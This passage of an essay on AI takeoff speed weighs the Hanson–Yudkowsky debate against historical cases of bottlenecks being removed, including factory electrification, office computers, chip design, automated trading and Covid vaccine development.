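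If another jump of this size came, Hanson expected the world economy to double every week to month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives longer times, of three weeks and three months. Hanson's shorter times are closer to the results of a statistical model in his 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. That model treats the industrial transition as unfinished, assumes that output will eventually double every 6.3 years, and gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next era. Another model in the paper fits the data nearly as well and gives anything from under three weeks to four years.

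The data cannot support much precision. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, and the older output figures are estimated from population figures that are themselves uncertain. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth, warned that with such data, fancy mathematics may be no more enlightening than "hand-wavy verbal debate". Under Hanson's preferred model, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming.

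Hanson argues that such jumps are rare because the many parts of an economy that grow much faster than the whole for a while nearly always slow down as they come to depend on everything else. He also argued in 1998 that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the speed at which society absorbs change has long limited growth. If so, an AI that produced a great many inventions would mostly add to the backlog of unused ideas.

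But Hanson thought machines that could do most human work might be an exception, because they would relieve "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy: human time and attention". About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He expected fast machine minds to take over the important decisions, and slow human committees and regulators to become marginal. Hanson therefore gives More's view much less support than one might expect. He doubts that a single AI project would outpace the rest of the world, but he thinks the whole economy could stop being limited by human speed.

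He expected some warning before the next transition. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and could grow a million-fold in the two years after that. The research group AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled quickly without first completing a slower doubling, as in Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff. It found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which the estimates are especially poor.

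### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Factory electrification is the best-studied example of how people removed a particular bottleneck, which growth rates for whole eras can't show. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that all the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work, so labourers spent much of their time moving materials around. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites an estimate that this handling made up over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill.

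American factories began to use electric motors in about 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and finally they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. By 1929, about 45 years after the first motors, electricity supplied 78 per cent of the power for driving machinery. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards.

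Damron's records from North Carolina help explain why factories were slow to adopt electricity. The share of cotton mills using it rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926, and the mills that switched became more productive than those that did not. But factories with water power switched more slowly than those with steam, probably because they had more money tied up in their old equipment. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, who may have found it harder to borrow. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres. Even with a better factory design from a cleverer engineer, an owner in 1900 would still have needed a loan and a power line.

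The handling problem did not return in its old form, but factories came to depend on power companies, so a new factory could not open until one had connected it.

### Computers in offices

The economic historian Paul David used the history of electrification in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, though New York and London had had generating stations since 1881.

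In offices, the slow step was passing information between people who each had to type, file or approve something. Personal computers made the typing much faster in the 1980s but did not change most of the passing and approving. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, observes that they also replaced single-purpose machines, such as dedicated word processors. Companies got better-looking reports but had to spend time on new software and on helping staff use it. David adds that some improvements, such as airline reservations at any hour, did not show up in the productivity figures.

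Computers removed a great deal of clerical work, but they did not lead to ever faster growth. Productivity growth in American business rose from about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3 per cent over the next decade, then fell back to roughly its old rate.

Electrification and office computing are good evidence that organisations can take decades to adapt to a powerful technology. They are weaker evidence about AI research, because a laboratory that already runs on software does not have to replace its building or its paper files.

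### Computers that help design computers

Chip design is a closer precedent for recursive self-improvement. Intel released its first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. Engineers had laid out its 2,300 transistors largely by hand. Software gradually took over the drawing, the wiring and much of the checking. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. The number of transistors on a chip therefore doubled about 25 times in 51 years, or about once every two years.

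Computers have helped design better computers for half a century, with steady exponential growth but no explosion. Engineers used the time they saved to design more complicated chips. People still had to choose the overall design, track down errors and build a more expensive factory for each new process. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

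Yudkowsky thinks the feedback was too weak for this to be a fair test. In his debate with Hanson, he guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, a new generation of chips would take about 19 months instead of 18. He put the figure at about 17 months if they had computers from ten years in the future, because the engineers' own thinking was the slow part.

He then asked readers to imagine researchers who were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, though he did not think this realistic. If the first doubling in speed took 18 months and each doubling halved the time to the next, the doublings would take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and any number of them would take less than 36 months in total.

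That calculation assumes that manufacturing speeds up as much as thinking. Suppose instead that making the chips takes 3 of the 18 months and cannot be sped up. The next doublings take 10.5 and 6.75 months, and later ones approach a minimum of 3 months. Replacing the human designers would still make progress up to six times as fast, but the explosion would slow to exponential growth, at a rate limited by manufacturing time.

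### Trading floors

Stock trading got rid of its slow human step almost entirely. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a person called a specialist brought buyers and sellers together. The rival Nasdaq market began displaying prices electronically in 1971, but New York did not automate most of its trading until 2006 and 2007. The typical time to complete an order there then fell from about ten seconds to less than one. Trading firms have since cut their reaction times to millionths of a second.

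A federal rule adopted in 2005 helped to bring this about. It stopped markets from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but only if a computer could trade at that price immediately. An exchange that relied on people risked losing business because other markets could ignore its prices.

Human speed then became a limit again, through rules that halt trading when prices fall sharply. American exchanges introduced these halts after the crash of 1987 to give people time to think. On 6 May 2010, share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Regulators and exchanges later added pauses for individual shares. Under the present rules, a 7 per cent fall in the main share index normally stops the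 whole market for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

These halts can be very long compared with the time a computer takes to trade, but they happen only in unusual conditions. They work because every trader has to use an exchange that can enforce them. Companies that train AI on their own chips have no such common exchange.

### Chess with a human partner

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer and decide which of its suggestions to trust. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov thought they won because they had a better way of working with their machines.

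For some years, human partners helped chess programs play better. But the programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them was usually making a mistake. Human partners could then add very little, roughly twenty years after a program first defeated a world champion. Nobody had to rebuild an industry or get a regulator's approval, and anyone could see from the results who played better.

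Two limits remain in chess. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers, the best players now draw nearly all their games, because even a much stronger program cannot beat near-perfect play. Ordinary tournaments still move at human speed because organisers ban computer help, since players and spectators come for human play.

### Vaccines designed in days

Chinese scientists shared the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. By 13 January the company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the genetic sequence for a vaccine. The American medicines regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the sequence was settled. If the design had been instant, the vaccine would have reached the public about three days sooner.

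Even those three days depended on years of research into related viruses. Most of the remaining time went on manufacturing the vaccine and testing it in people. In the main trial, researchers gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a dummy injection, with a second dose four weeks later, and then waited for some of them to fall ill. By the final analysis, 196 had fallen ill, 185 of whom had received the dummy. The regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Even a superintelligence that could analyse the results in a moment would have had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease.

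Still, the whole process was much quicker than usual. The previous record holder, the mumps vaccine, had taken about four years in the 1960s. This time, governments paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and companies ran stages of testing in parallel instead of one after another. Most of the time saved came from money and a willingness to risk it.

The wait got even shorter once regulators trusted the general design. On 30 June 2022 the American regulator asked for boosters that covered newer variants, and it authorised them two months later. It relied on animal tests and on human results from similar vaccines instead of requiring another trial of 30,000 people. Regulators did not extend that trust to entirely new vaccines for other diseases, which still take years to test.

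### When a bottleneck gives way

In these cases, people removed a bottleneck when a substitute could do the work, somebody profited from using it, the law allowed it, and they could rebuild the system around it.

A substitute removes a bottleneck only if it replaces the slow step. Design software took over drawing circuits but did not replace the judgement of chip engineers, so it did not produce an explosion. The profit from switching to a substitute can also be smaller than it looks. Damron cites an estimate that energy was 0.5 to 3 per cent of a factory's production costs, so an owner who swapped a steam engine for a motor saved little. The large gains came from rearranging the factory, which cost much more.

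The law can remove bottlenecks or impose them. It pushed exchanges towards automatic trading but also required them to have trading halts. Some bottlenecks seem to have been removed faster than others mainly because less had to be rebuilt. An exchange could connect its customers to a new computer system within a few years, whereas mill owners had to wait for power lines and for old equipment to wear out.

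These conditions explain the past better than they predict the future. Whenever a bottleneck lasts, one can say afterwards that the substitute was not good enough or that the system was too hard to rebuild. The conditions also give little indication of when a bottleneck will be removed. Many factories could have legally and profitably given each machine its own motor years before most of them did.

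### Which cases people remember

People remember a removed bottleneck as an invention, but they may not notice one that has lasted. A list of famous inventions therefore makes bottlenecks look easier to remove than they are. For example, playing a Beethoven string quartet still takes four people as long as it did in his time, and children still spend about twelve years at school. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in American construction was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970.

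The opposite bias is possible too. Economists have studied electrification and office computers closely because they spread puzzlingly slowly, while a change that took three months and went smoothly would have attracted less attention. A fairer test would start with a list of the bottlenecks people complained about in 1950 and count how many had been removed by 2000. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson offers such a count.

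This problem is worse for Yudkowsky's examples from the history of life. He gives only two, the first replicator and the human brain, and he chose them because they changed so much. They show that a process can escape an old limit, but not how often promising new processes fail to do so.

### Whether human cases can bound a superintelligence

The innovators in all the modern cases were human. In 1998 Hanson asked the Extropians list whether anyone except Yudkowsky found Yudkowsky's first post a persuasive technical analysis of the timing. Yudkowsky replied that economic equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race, and that it was "utterly absurd" to extend them to superintelligence.

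Slow thinking caused only some of the delays, so these cases are still relevant to a superintelligence. Office managers took years to work out how to use computers well, and a superintelligence might have told them in an afternoon. But the mill owner more than 30 kilometres from a hydroelectric plant needed a power line. A superintelligence could have planned the line more cheaply or invented a better generator, but somebody would still have had to build either one.

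Past delays also apply only to those who have to use the same methods. Researchers could have cut the months of waiting in the Covid-19 vaccine trials to a few weeks by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. Regulators knew about this option in 2020 but preferred ordinary trials, partly because there was no reliable cure. British scientists did infect volunteers in early 2021, but to study the disease. An AI could have shortened the wait without any new idea, but it would have needed permission to use this method.

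So we can't use these cases to set a maximum speed for a superintelligence. They are most informative about work that still needs buildings, volunteers or somebody's consent, and least informative about how an AI company changes its own research methods. Such a company can replace a human reviewer with a program in a day, has a strong reason to do so and usually faces no law against it. In this it resembles a stock exchange more than a cotton mill. But the exchange already had computers that could match orders as well as a specialist, while an AI company still needs a program whose judgement is as good as its best researchers'.
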